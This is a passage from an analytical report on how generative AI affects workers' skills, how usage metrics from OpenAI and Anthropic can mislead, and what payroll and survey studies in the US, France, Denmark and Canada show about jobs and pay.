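Unlike the Polish doctors, apprentices are still learning their skills. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Within each school, the researchers randomly gave some apprentices ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the others worked without the internet, as they do in their vocational exams. All the apprentices did the same first task, then one task from the national curriculum and two from the more advanced work of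 software or network engineers.

On the two tasks beyond their training, apprentices with AI scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher. Across all three tasks, AI roughly doubled scores. Part of the gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have handed in nothing, especially on the hardest tasks. These large gains in assisted performance could let such workers do jobs that now go to people with degrees, if employers hire them.

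After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used AI for the task understood the material at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks. In Shen and Tamkin's study, by contrast, developers who learned a new library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. One likely reason for the difference is that Shen and Tamkin's control group had instructions and web search, while the German control group had no internet, which made it easier for the apprentices with AI to do better by comparison.

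Like other immediate tests, this one can't show whether the apprentices retained what ChatGPT had just explained to them. They also didn't have to do a task alone, such as building a network configuration, which is harder than answering questions about one. A surprise test six weeks later, with a new task of this kind to do alone, would measure both. Finding out whether apprentices who use AI every day for a year stop trying to solve problems unaided would take a much longer trial, and by its end many of the control group would be using AI on their own.

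### Pilots and the requirement to practise

Airlines have dealt with skill loss from automation for decades. Researchers measure it in simulators, and the results depend on the skill. Margondai and colleagues summarize a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' ability to handle the controls had stayed largely intact, but that they were worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a later study in which automation had weakened manual skills as well. Both findings can be true if pilots fly a little less precisely by hand but still well enough to land.

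Aviation also makes practice compulsory. European and American rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or a simulator. Pilots must also pass regular simulator checks, in which the examiner can introduce a failure of an engine or other system. The 90-day rule mainly maintains hand-flying skills, which held up best in Casner's study. The simulator checks matter more because they make pilots diagnose problems under pressure.

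Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters about the Polish study, propose that hospitals schedule practice with AI switched off and separately record performance with and without it. They argue that doctors who have AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmless as long as they can still manage when the AI fails or misleads them. An AI-off session would be both practice and a withdrawal test, and the hospital could plan it, unlike an outage.

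The more the AI helps, the more detection falls when doctors practice without it. Suppose AI raises detection by 8 points and doctors work without it one day in twenty. Average detection then falls by 8/20 = 0.4 points. If this practice fully prevented a 6-point loss on days when AI was unavailable, it would make up for that fall only if AI was missing from at least 0.4/6, or about 7%, of the remaining examinations. That is a high rate of downtime for a reliable machine. The case for practice is stronger if doctors also need their own skill while the AI is on, for example to find growths it misses or to notice that part of the bowel is out of view. Hospitals could avoid lowering detection for patients by using simulators for practice, as airlines do.

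### Novices and experts

There is strong evidence, including from randomized experiments, that AI improves novices' work while they have it. The evidence on what they can do afterwards is weaker and mixed. It points to a gain among customer-support agents and no immediate loss among the apprentices. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed neither a gain nor a loss, although their extra year or more of practice might have been expected to help them. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that law students who used AI early in a project still benefited once they could no longer use it. These results are more favourable than those of the Turkish school trial, where pupils could copy answers and hand them in.

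According to Brosch and colleagues, Autor and colleagues (2026) found in a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that AI improved junior lawyers' work more than senior lawyers' while they had it, but that only senior lawyers' unaided work had improved afterwards. The AEA RCT Registry entry *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* appears to describe the same trial. Lawyers draft sections of patents and criticize existing drafts, with and without AI, and do so again three months later. Raters who don't know which lawyers had AI mark the results.

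The senior lawyers may have learned more because they could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The customer-support novices could learn without that judgement, since a customer's reply showed within a minute whether a suggestion had worked. A patent lawyer may wait years to find out whether a claim was well drafted. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by giving novices in the same job fast or slow feedback.

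In customer service, AI adds little to experts' performance while they are using it, and sometimes slightly lowers the quality of their work. The evidence does not clearly show whether experts' unassisted skill rises or falls. The Polish doctors got worse, the experienced Norwegians stayed about the same, the best Japanese doctors kept improving, and the senior patent lawyers gained. Each result comes from one study, and the only sizeable loss, among the Polish doctors, comes from the study with the most obvious rival explanations. Trials by the research group METR compare how fast experienced developers work with and without AI, but do not measure whether the developers' own skill has changed.

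Experts fear more skill loss than this evidence shows. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. They may still be right, because the studies of AI at work mostly cover months, and only the Japanese one followed people for as long as three years. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

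## What usage data can and cannot show

Few organisations that give people AI will later take it away, as the accountants' employer did, so most rely on usage metrics, which are counts or labels taken from records or surveys of AI use. These metrics are cheap to collect and cover millions of people, so they will probably shape opinion about mass access long before most trials finish.

### What the metrics count

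The number of activated accounts shows only how many people have logged in at least once, and in Estonia most of the students who had done so were not using the app every week. The number of weekly users is a better measure, but it doesn't separate light use from heavy use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sent one message in the seven days before the start of a month as active, so a person who asked for a single recipe is counted the same as one who used ChatGPT for work all week.

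Message counts measure how intensively people use AI, but they depend on the product. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that a typical chat in which Claude wrote a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while a typical session producing one in Claude Code, its programming agent, had a single human prompt. The Claude Code user probably handed over more of the work.

Survey answers about how much time AI saves are unstable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in one year. The tools improved over that year, so the actual time saved probably didn't fall that far. Developers may have got used to the new pace or started counting the time they spend correcting AI output, or different people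 may have answered.

A survey by the research group Epoch AI found that workers use 66% of AI outputs with at most minor changes. This could mean that the outputs are good or that workers barely check them.

### How Anthropic labels conversations

Researchers can learn more about how people use AI from automatic labels than from a count. The best-known labels come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in a sample. For the March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from one week in February and sorted them into five types.

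| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task and takes the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check their own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

The labels "augmentation" and "automation" describe the form of a single conversation. Whether AI augments or replaces a worker depends on what happens to that person's job and pay.

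In September 2025, Anthropic reported an automation share of about 50% on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and 77% among businesses whose own software calls Claude. The February sample showed slightly more augmentation on Claude.ai, though Fan notes that directive use was still the most common single type, at 32.6%. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to more automated tools at the same time, so a change in one product's share can reflect which products people use as well as how they use them.

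Anthropic has also studied 574,740 conversations with students. About 47% were "Direct", meaning the student asked for something and took it with little further engagement. In the same records, students mostly handed over creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). These figures justify concern, but a "Direct" conversation could be a student asking for a finished essay or one asking for ten practice questions before an exam.

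### What OpenAI records

OpenAI labels messages as asking, doing or expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and expressing as sharing views or feelings without wanting either.

ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that, in a 2025 OpenAI study, nearly half of ChatGPT use was "asking" and 40% was "doing", and about 70% was unrelated to work. The Independent puts asking at just over half and doing at 35%, probably because it quotes figures from the end of the study period instead of the average. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it.

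The split between asking and doing does not reliably separate learning from dependence. The most common message from the Turkish pupils with GPT Base was "What is the answer?", which would probably count as asking. The data also leave out many of the people in national programmes. They cover only individuals' free and paid plans, so they would include Malta's subscriptions but not the ChatGPT Edu accounts in Estonia and Kazakhstan. OpenAI's adoption figures exclude everyone under 18.

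Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversation logs, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The donors came from a website for paid online tasks, so they don't represent their countries, but their histories show how each person's use changed over time. Among 449 long-standing users, the share of conversations classified as "doing" fell by 3 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, which were typically 20 months apart, while "asking" fell by 10.6 points and "expressing" rose by 13.7.

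That is only mild evidence against the idea that people delegate more and more, because the software applied the expressing label too freely. A human reader agreed with the label in only 35% of cases, and the rest were mostly asking or doing. Some donors may also have moved their delegating to another product.

### "They keep coming back, so it helps them"

Defenders of mass access often argue that AI must help people because they use it heavily and keep coming back. Most users choose AI freely, and adults are usually decent judges of which tools are worth using. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

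The argument that repeat use shows AI benefits people holds only if people in general come back, not just those who remain in the data. They must also return because AI helps with their tasks, and that help must leave them better off.

Usage records mostly cover people who chose to start using AI and have not stopped. OpenAI's sample left out anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days. The company's count of the kinds of task a person has tried can only grow, because it is cumulative. Some of the growth may also come from new features, such as the image generator that OpenAI released in April 2026.

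The same problem affects Anthropic's evidence that people learn to use AI better. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, and about 4 points more likely after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country. Anthropic thinks people may be learning by doing, but warns that it doesn't observe those who have left.

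A 4-point gap in success rates between new and longer-term users could arise solely because less successful users are more likely to leave. Suppose half of new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 76%, for an average of 68%. If a quarter of the first half and three-quarters of the second are still there six months later, the average among those who remain is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 76 = 72%, although nobody has improved. Claude also classifies which conversations succeeded, and even a real improvement would be in how well people perform with AI help.

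People also use several products. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini looks like a lost user to OpenAI and a new one to Google. A ministry sees only its official accounts, so low use of a school app may mean that pupils use something else at home. Still, ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, so a great many people surely come back.

### Developers who felt faster

The best test of whether people return to AI because it helps them comes from the first of METR's trials with programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer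 could use AI on each task.

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* attributes the extra time to fixing errors, steering the AI and waiting for it.

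The programmers were free to ignore the AI on every task, and they used it anyway. People can therefore keep using a tool that slows them down and sincerely report that it speeds them up. But the trial was small and covered large projects that the programmers knew very well. It also used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's much stronger agents help.

### Developers who would not work without AI

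METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers finished 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers finished 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR does not trust these figures, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

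A trial can miss a large gain from AI if participants hold back a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 2 hours with it and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial would show no saving. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, and that AI helps developers more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier.

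People's estimates of the benefit still look too high. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may use AI for quick extras, such as a dashboard that a project didn't need. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

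The typical respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month. METR calls this weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries and some people offered more than they earned. Even an exact figure would be ambiguous, because becoming dependent on AI can also make people willing to pay more for it. The report writer, for example, would lose 35 points by giving up AI now, but only 22 if her own skill had kept pace with her colleagues'.

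Refusing to work without AI is ambiguous in the same way. One programmer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Such a refusal could reflect a sensible preference for a faster tool or a loss of persistence. It also complicates withdrawal tests, because the people who would struggle most without AI are the least likely to volunteer.

### Two towns with the same dashboard

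Even if AI helps people with their tasks, its usage can rise whether or not it leaves them better off. Suppose two towns give residents an AI assistant in January, and each user sends one message for every task they give it.

| | Town A, January to December | Town B, January to December |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 4,000 → 6,000 | 4,000 → 6,000 |
| Messages per user per week | 20 → 30 | 20 → 30 |
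| Conversations labelled automation | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| All tasks per user per week, with or without AI | 40 → 60 | 40 → 40 |
| Average unassisted score | 60 → 65 | 60 → 55 |

The first three rows show the dashboard figures, which are identical for the two towns. In Town A, people learn from the assistant and take on more tasks, giving AI half of them throughout the year. For example, a woman who now understands how grant applications work writes them for three clubs instead of one. In Town B, people do the same tasks as before but give AI three-quarters of them instead of half. A man who used to write his own letters to the council now asks the assistant to write every one. If scores in a similar town without AI stayed at 60, the assistant built skill in Town A and reduced it in Town B.

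The fourth row would be useful to a government, but it still measures reliance. People in a third town might give AI as many tasks as people in Town B do, all of them formatting and filing, and lose no important skills. Only a test without AI, like the one at the end of Google's trial in Sierra Leone, shows whether people have lost skills that matter.

### When the label is wrong

More detailed labels would help only a little. A request to translate a letter looks much the same whether it comes from a professional translator in a hurry or a student who is supposed to be learning the language. Fan points out that none of the data sources record what the user already knows. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that its labels improved substantially when the classifier saw several conversations from the same person. Seeing more conversations gives a better idea of what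 the person is trying to do, but not of what they could do without AI.

Labels are also often wrong. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked 194 conversations by hand, the asking, doing and expressing labels matched the human ones 81% of the time. Errors like these make real differences look smaller.

Suppose half of users delegate, and they later score 55 on a test without AI, while the others score 65. The true difference is 10 points. If the label is right for 80% of people in each group, those labelled as delegators are a mixture of 80% real delegators and 20% others:

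labelled delegators: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 65 = 57

labelled non-delegators: 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 55 = 63

The measured difference is now 6 points, 40% smaller than the true difference of 10. Detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many people (1/0.6²). The error shrinks the difference more when delegators are rare. If only a fifth of users delegate, half of those labelled as delegators are not, and the measured difference falls to about 4.4 points. With hundreds of conversations per person, random errors mostly average out, so labelling people by their whole history is better than labelling them by one chat.

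This calculation assumes that classification errors are unrelated to users' skill. If the classifier tends to mistake the short, clumsy messages of weak writers for delegation, delegators will look less skilled than they are, and delegation could appear to harm skill when it does not.

A survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's June report came closest to linking labels to learning. About 68% said they learned more with AI, and the share was about the same whether people delegated a lot or a little. Anthropic says this does not rule out skill erosion, because people were judging their own learning. The METR programmers misjudged their speed by 39 percentage points, and speed is easier to notice than learning.

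The delegation measure in that survey was also imprecise, because Anthropic looked at no more than 20 sessions per person, and as few as five for some. For a person who delegates half the time, the margin of error is about 22 points either way with 20 sessions and 44 with five. Such noise tends to make any relationship look weaker than it is. Heavier delegators were still more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, but the survey could easily have missed a modest effect on learning.

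### When the metric becomes a target

Usage metrics become less informative when people have a reason to raise them. Amazon built an internal leaderboard called Kirorank that ranked employees by how much they used AI. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, employees responded by running AI agents excessively, which raised costs without producing more work. Amazon shut the leaderboard down. Heavy use had been some sign that an employee found AI worthwhile, but once it earned a higher rank, it could just as well mean that the employee wanted the rank.

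Spending is no better as a guide. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said this had not led to a measurable increase in completed projects. Governments face the same temptation, on a larger scale, to judge AI programs by how much they are used. If a minister's success depends on the number of activated accounts, schools will have pupils activate them in class, and the total will not show whether anyone wanted an account.

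Counting output instead of use helps only partly. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that research output grew less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job, but that coding agents have still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

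Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared changes at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over to how much software the firms produced or to employment. With AI agents, human code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

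## Augmentation and replacement in jobs and pay

A programmer who produces more code with an AI agent may get a raise, stay at the same pay, or lose the job to a colleague who can now do the work of two. Records of AI use can't show which of these will happen, because that depends largely on how much software people want to buy.

Augmentation means that AI raises what a person can do or earn while the person still does a valued part of the work. Replacement means that AI does the work and makes the person's contribution or job unnecessary. People apply both words to a single conversation, to one worker's tasks and to the demand for a whole occupation, and often switch between these levels without noticing.

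### From one conversation to a whole occupation

If a customer-support agent has an AI write up her notes after each call, Anthropic's classifier would label the conversation automation, because she hands over a task and takes the result. But if she spends the saved minutes on customers with difficult problems, AI has augmented her work. Conversely, if a shop owner asks an AI to explain a lease clause by clause, Anthropic counts the conversation as learning, a form of augmentation. But if the owner would otherwise have paid a lawyer, AI has also replaced an hour of the lawyer's work.

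How AI affects a worker's job and pay depends largely on which tasks it takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that technology that does the easy parts of a job leaves work that fewer people can do, so pay may rise while employment falls. Technology that does the expert parts may lower pay. Satellite navigation is a plausible example of the second kind, because it let people drive taxis without memorising a city's streets.

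Customer demand affects employment in an occupation as much as the technology does. If 100 support agents can each handle 15% more calls, about the gain in the customer-support study, and call volume stays the same, the firm needs only 87 agents (100/1.15), or 13% fewer. With the same productivity gain but 15% more calls, it needs all 100.

Demand can grow because the work gets cheaper. If pay is the firm's only cost and competition makes it pass on the whole saving, the price of a call falls by 13%. The number of calls is then multiplied by 1.15^ε and the number of agents by 1.15^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price.

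| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Change in calls | Change in agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −13% |
| 0.5 | +7% | −7% |
| 1 | +15% | None |
| 2 | +32% | +15% |

Technical support probably belongs near the top of the table, because people call when something breaks, whatever the price. Custom software may belong nearer the bottom, since many small firms want some but can't afford it. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the same two opposing forces and reports that their net effect on total employment is still uncertain.

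### Telling the two apart

| Outcome | Sign of replacement | Sign of augmentation | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Fewer jobs than expected | As many or more | Occupations or firms with less AI, before and after |
| Hours | Shorter hours for the same people | Same hours, more output | The same workers before they had AI, and workers without it |
| Pay | The same person earns less | The same person earns more | Individuals over time, alongside similar people without AI |
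| Entry-level hiring | Employers take on fewer beginners | Hiring of beginners holds up | Beginners in less exposed jobs, and experienced people in the same jobs |
| Tasks in the job | People mostly pass on AI output | People take on harder or new tasks | Time spent on each task, before and after |

Any of these outcomes can mislead when taken alone. Average pay, for example, can rise because junior jobs disappear. A team with eight senior staff on $60,000 and four juniors on $30,000 has an average salary of $50,000. If two juniors leave and the firm uses AI instead of replacing them, the average rises 8% to $54,000, although nobody got a raise. To avoid this error, researchers need to follow the same people over time and look separately at what new recruits earn.

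Employment figures have a different weakness. They change for many reasons, so a fall in the number of translators could reflect AI, a recession or a government cutting its translation work. Most studies therefore compare occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Exposure describes only what AI could do in a job, so AI may augment workers in a highly exposed job rather than replace them.

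### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of each task.

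Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. That is a slight slowdown at most, and the researchers see no evidence of widespread job losses.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, it would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of 89, so the shortfall is 21/110, or 19%. The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025. Almost half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs.

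The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's conversation labels. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automation conversations were one SD more common. The link weakened steadily with age. The augmentation labels had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew 2.4 points more for each additional SD of augmentation conversations. The labels therefore seem to contain some information about occupations, though they are little help in judging whether any single person is gaining or losing.

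Base pay followed a similar trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Pay may be slow to adjust, or AI may have taken over expert tasks in some jobs and easy ones in others, with opposite effects on pay. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that AI affects most.

### Other explanations for the gap

American interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, and if they hurt office jobs more than others, the result would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI only narrowed from 17.9 points to 17.8. This check is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly captures effects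 on industries that make goods. Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

Many firms also hired too many office workers during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only undid the boom, which was over by November 2022, but the remaining 17 took young people's relative employment in the most exposed jobs well below its pre-pandemic level. Leaving out technology firms changed the result only slightly, so a correction in that industry can't be the main cause.

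Exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT, so the parallel-trends assumption fails, which is a problem for any causal claim. A steady decline that began in mid-2020 would also fit the later data, but it would need a cause that lasted six years and hit young people in particular. Remote work is one candidate, because it makes beginners harder to supervise. Accounting for it reduces the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points in the payroll data, but the economists Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that it explains much more.

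Controlling for education changes the estimate most, halving the gap to 9.1 points when occupations with similar shares of graduates are compared. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, with a 95% range from a loss of 19 to a gain of 3. The right estimate depends on why graduates are struggling. Researchers should control for education if pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, but doing so also removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at what universities teach.

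A general hiring freeze would also hurt young workers most. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks when hiring slows, even if nobody is fired. Jobs that require a degree depend especially on hiring people over 21, and these jobs tend to be more exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which a hiring freeze doesn't easily explain.

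The most troubling question is how well the payroll data represent the country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, with a range from a loss of 5.5 to a gain of 1.1. Over a comparable period, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and include few new ones. Young people whom large employers no longer hire may be finding exposed jobs at small companies. AI probably explains part of the gap, because the gap has kept widening for so long and follows automation so closely. But the national shortfall could be far below 19%.

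### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The institute attributes the gap to people employers never hired and names AI as a possible cause.

The figure depends on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown, which nobody knows. For a group of 50 million workers, growth of 1.5% a year over six and a half years adds about 5.1 million jobs, and growth of 1% adds about 3.3 million. Choosing the lower rate would eliminate a shortfall of 1.5 million. The years before the pandemic were unusually good for office work, with low interest rates and fast growth in technology.

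White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This is more informative because it doesn't depend on an assumed trend. But April 2023 was soon after the pandemic hiring boom, so the fall has the same alternative explanations as the young workers' gap, and this comparison offers fewer ways to test them.

### France, Denmark and Canada

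France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris found a pattern like the American one. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative records of hiring with a survey of firms' AI use. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed jobs. Endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

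When hiring and departures fall together, a firm can stay almost the same size while taking on fewer new people. A department of 100 people that hires 20 and loses 20 each year stays at 100. With the French falls of 28% in hiring and 23% in departures, it would hire about 14 and lose about 15. It would shrink by about one person that year, but about six fewer young people would get a job there.

The French firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment, but that comparison could miss a shortfall among young workers. In the American ADP data, people aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of employees, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers would come to about 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 = 1.1% of all jobs, too little to stand out in total headcount.

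The strongest evidence against large effects comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots. Workers reported being more productive, and many had new tasks related to AI. Yet a comparison of changes among adopters and others found no effect on earnings or hours.

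The estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% after two years, according to *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, an account of the same research. It reports the same null result for heavy users, for workplaces that had invested heavily in AI and for early-career jobs. AI had changed the work people did, but it had not changed their earnings.

The Danish early-career result conflicts with the American one, and timing can't fully explain why, because the gap in the ADP data was already about 13 points in 2024. The Danish study compares workers and workplaces that used chatbots with others that didn't, so it would miss a change that affected both equally, such as employers throughout an occupation hiring fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve. The American study compares occupations, so it would detect that change, along with anything else that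 happened to office work in those years. Denmark also has a different labour market, and the Danish data stop before AI agents became as capable as they are now.

Canadian evidence suggests that AI has played a small part at most in recent employment changes. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that hiring fell regardless of exposure and that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the decline.

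A slowdown in both exposed and unexposed jobs suggests a cause broader than AI. Mehdi and Frenette list post-pandemic adjustment, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States as possible causes, but can't separate their effects from AI's. In the three months to November 2025, Canadian hiring was 22% below its 2017–2019 average and layoffs were 9% below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site. France has the same combination of few hires and few departures, with no obvious link to AI.

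Swedish research suggests that both accounts can be right, because a weak economy could reduce the number of vacancies while AI changes who fills them. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy. In fields exposed to AI, though, young people are finding it harder to get jobs while employment of older workers rises.

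### Why individual gains may not add up

When a worker earns more with AI, part of the gain can come at other people's expense, so it doesn't follow that everyone would earn more if everyone had AI. In the job market, for example, a better cover letter moves one applicant ahead of another.

Ten translators might each earn €2,000 a month by translating 100 pages at €20 a page. One of them gets an AI assistant, translates 200 pages and earns €4,000. If clients still want only 1,000 pages in total, the other nine share the remaining 800 and earn about €1,780 each. A study that compared her with the others would put the gain from AI at more than €2,200 a month, even though the ten together earn the same as before.

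Once all ten translators have the assistant, each is back to 100 pages, now in half the time. They might enjoy shorter days, but more likely some will cut their prices to win work from the others. If the price falls to €10 a page, each earns €1,000. Every conversation with the assistant would still count as augmentation, and each translator would probably describe her work that way too.

The clients, however, save €10,000 a month, and whatever they spend it on creates work for somebody. They may also order translations that used to be too expensive, which would put the translators in the lower rows of the elasticity table. So the population can gain even when the workers who use AI don't. A government that wants to know whether its programme raises incomes has to follow both the people it trains and the people they compete with.

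The time that AI saves can also be lost before it raises anyone's pay. At the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied, AI sped up coding, but human review then delayed the work.

### If AI does the work that beginners learn from

Entry-level jobs help workers become experts. AI may be better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, although the pattern was no longer significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for education. If AI does mainly replace codified knowledge, experienced workers are safe for now, but it is unclear who will eventually replace them.

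Garicano and Rayo, Ide, and Afrouzi and colleagues have modelled how automating junior tasks could remove the training that produces experts. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo start from apprenticeship, in which a novice with no money works in exchange for training. A law firm might pay a trainee £30,000 a year and spend £5,000 of a partner's time teaching her. If her drafting is worth £35,000, the firm breaks even. When an AI can do the same drafting for £10,000, her work is worth only that much, and the firm loses £25,000 a year by training her.

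A trainee might be happy to cover the firm's loss on her training, especially if AI will also make her more valuable once she is an expert. But if she has no savings, she may struggle to borrow the money, because a bank can't repossess her knowledge if she defaults. The firm won't pay either, because she could take her skills to a competitor. Training that would benefit everyone therefore may not happen. AI could also have the opposite effect if it makes trained people so much more productive that they can repay the cost of their training in less time.

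In Enrique Ide's model, young people acquire tacit skills by working alongside experienced workers. Automation lets experienced workers do more by themselves, so output rises at once, but the next generation is less skilled and growth slows. An AI assistant can partly compensate by helping people who never acquired the skills, though it also gives them less reason to acquire them.

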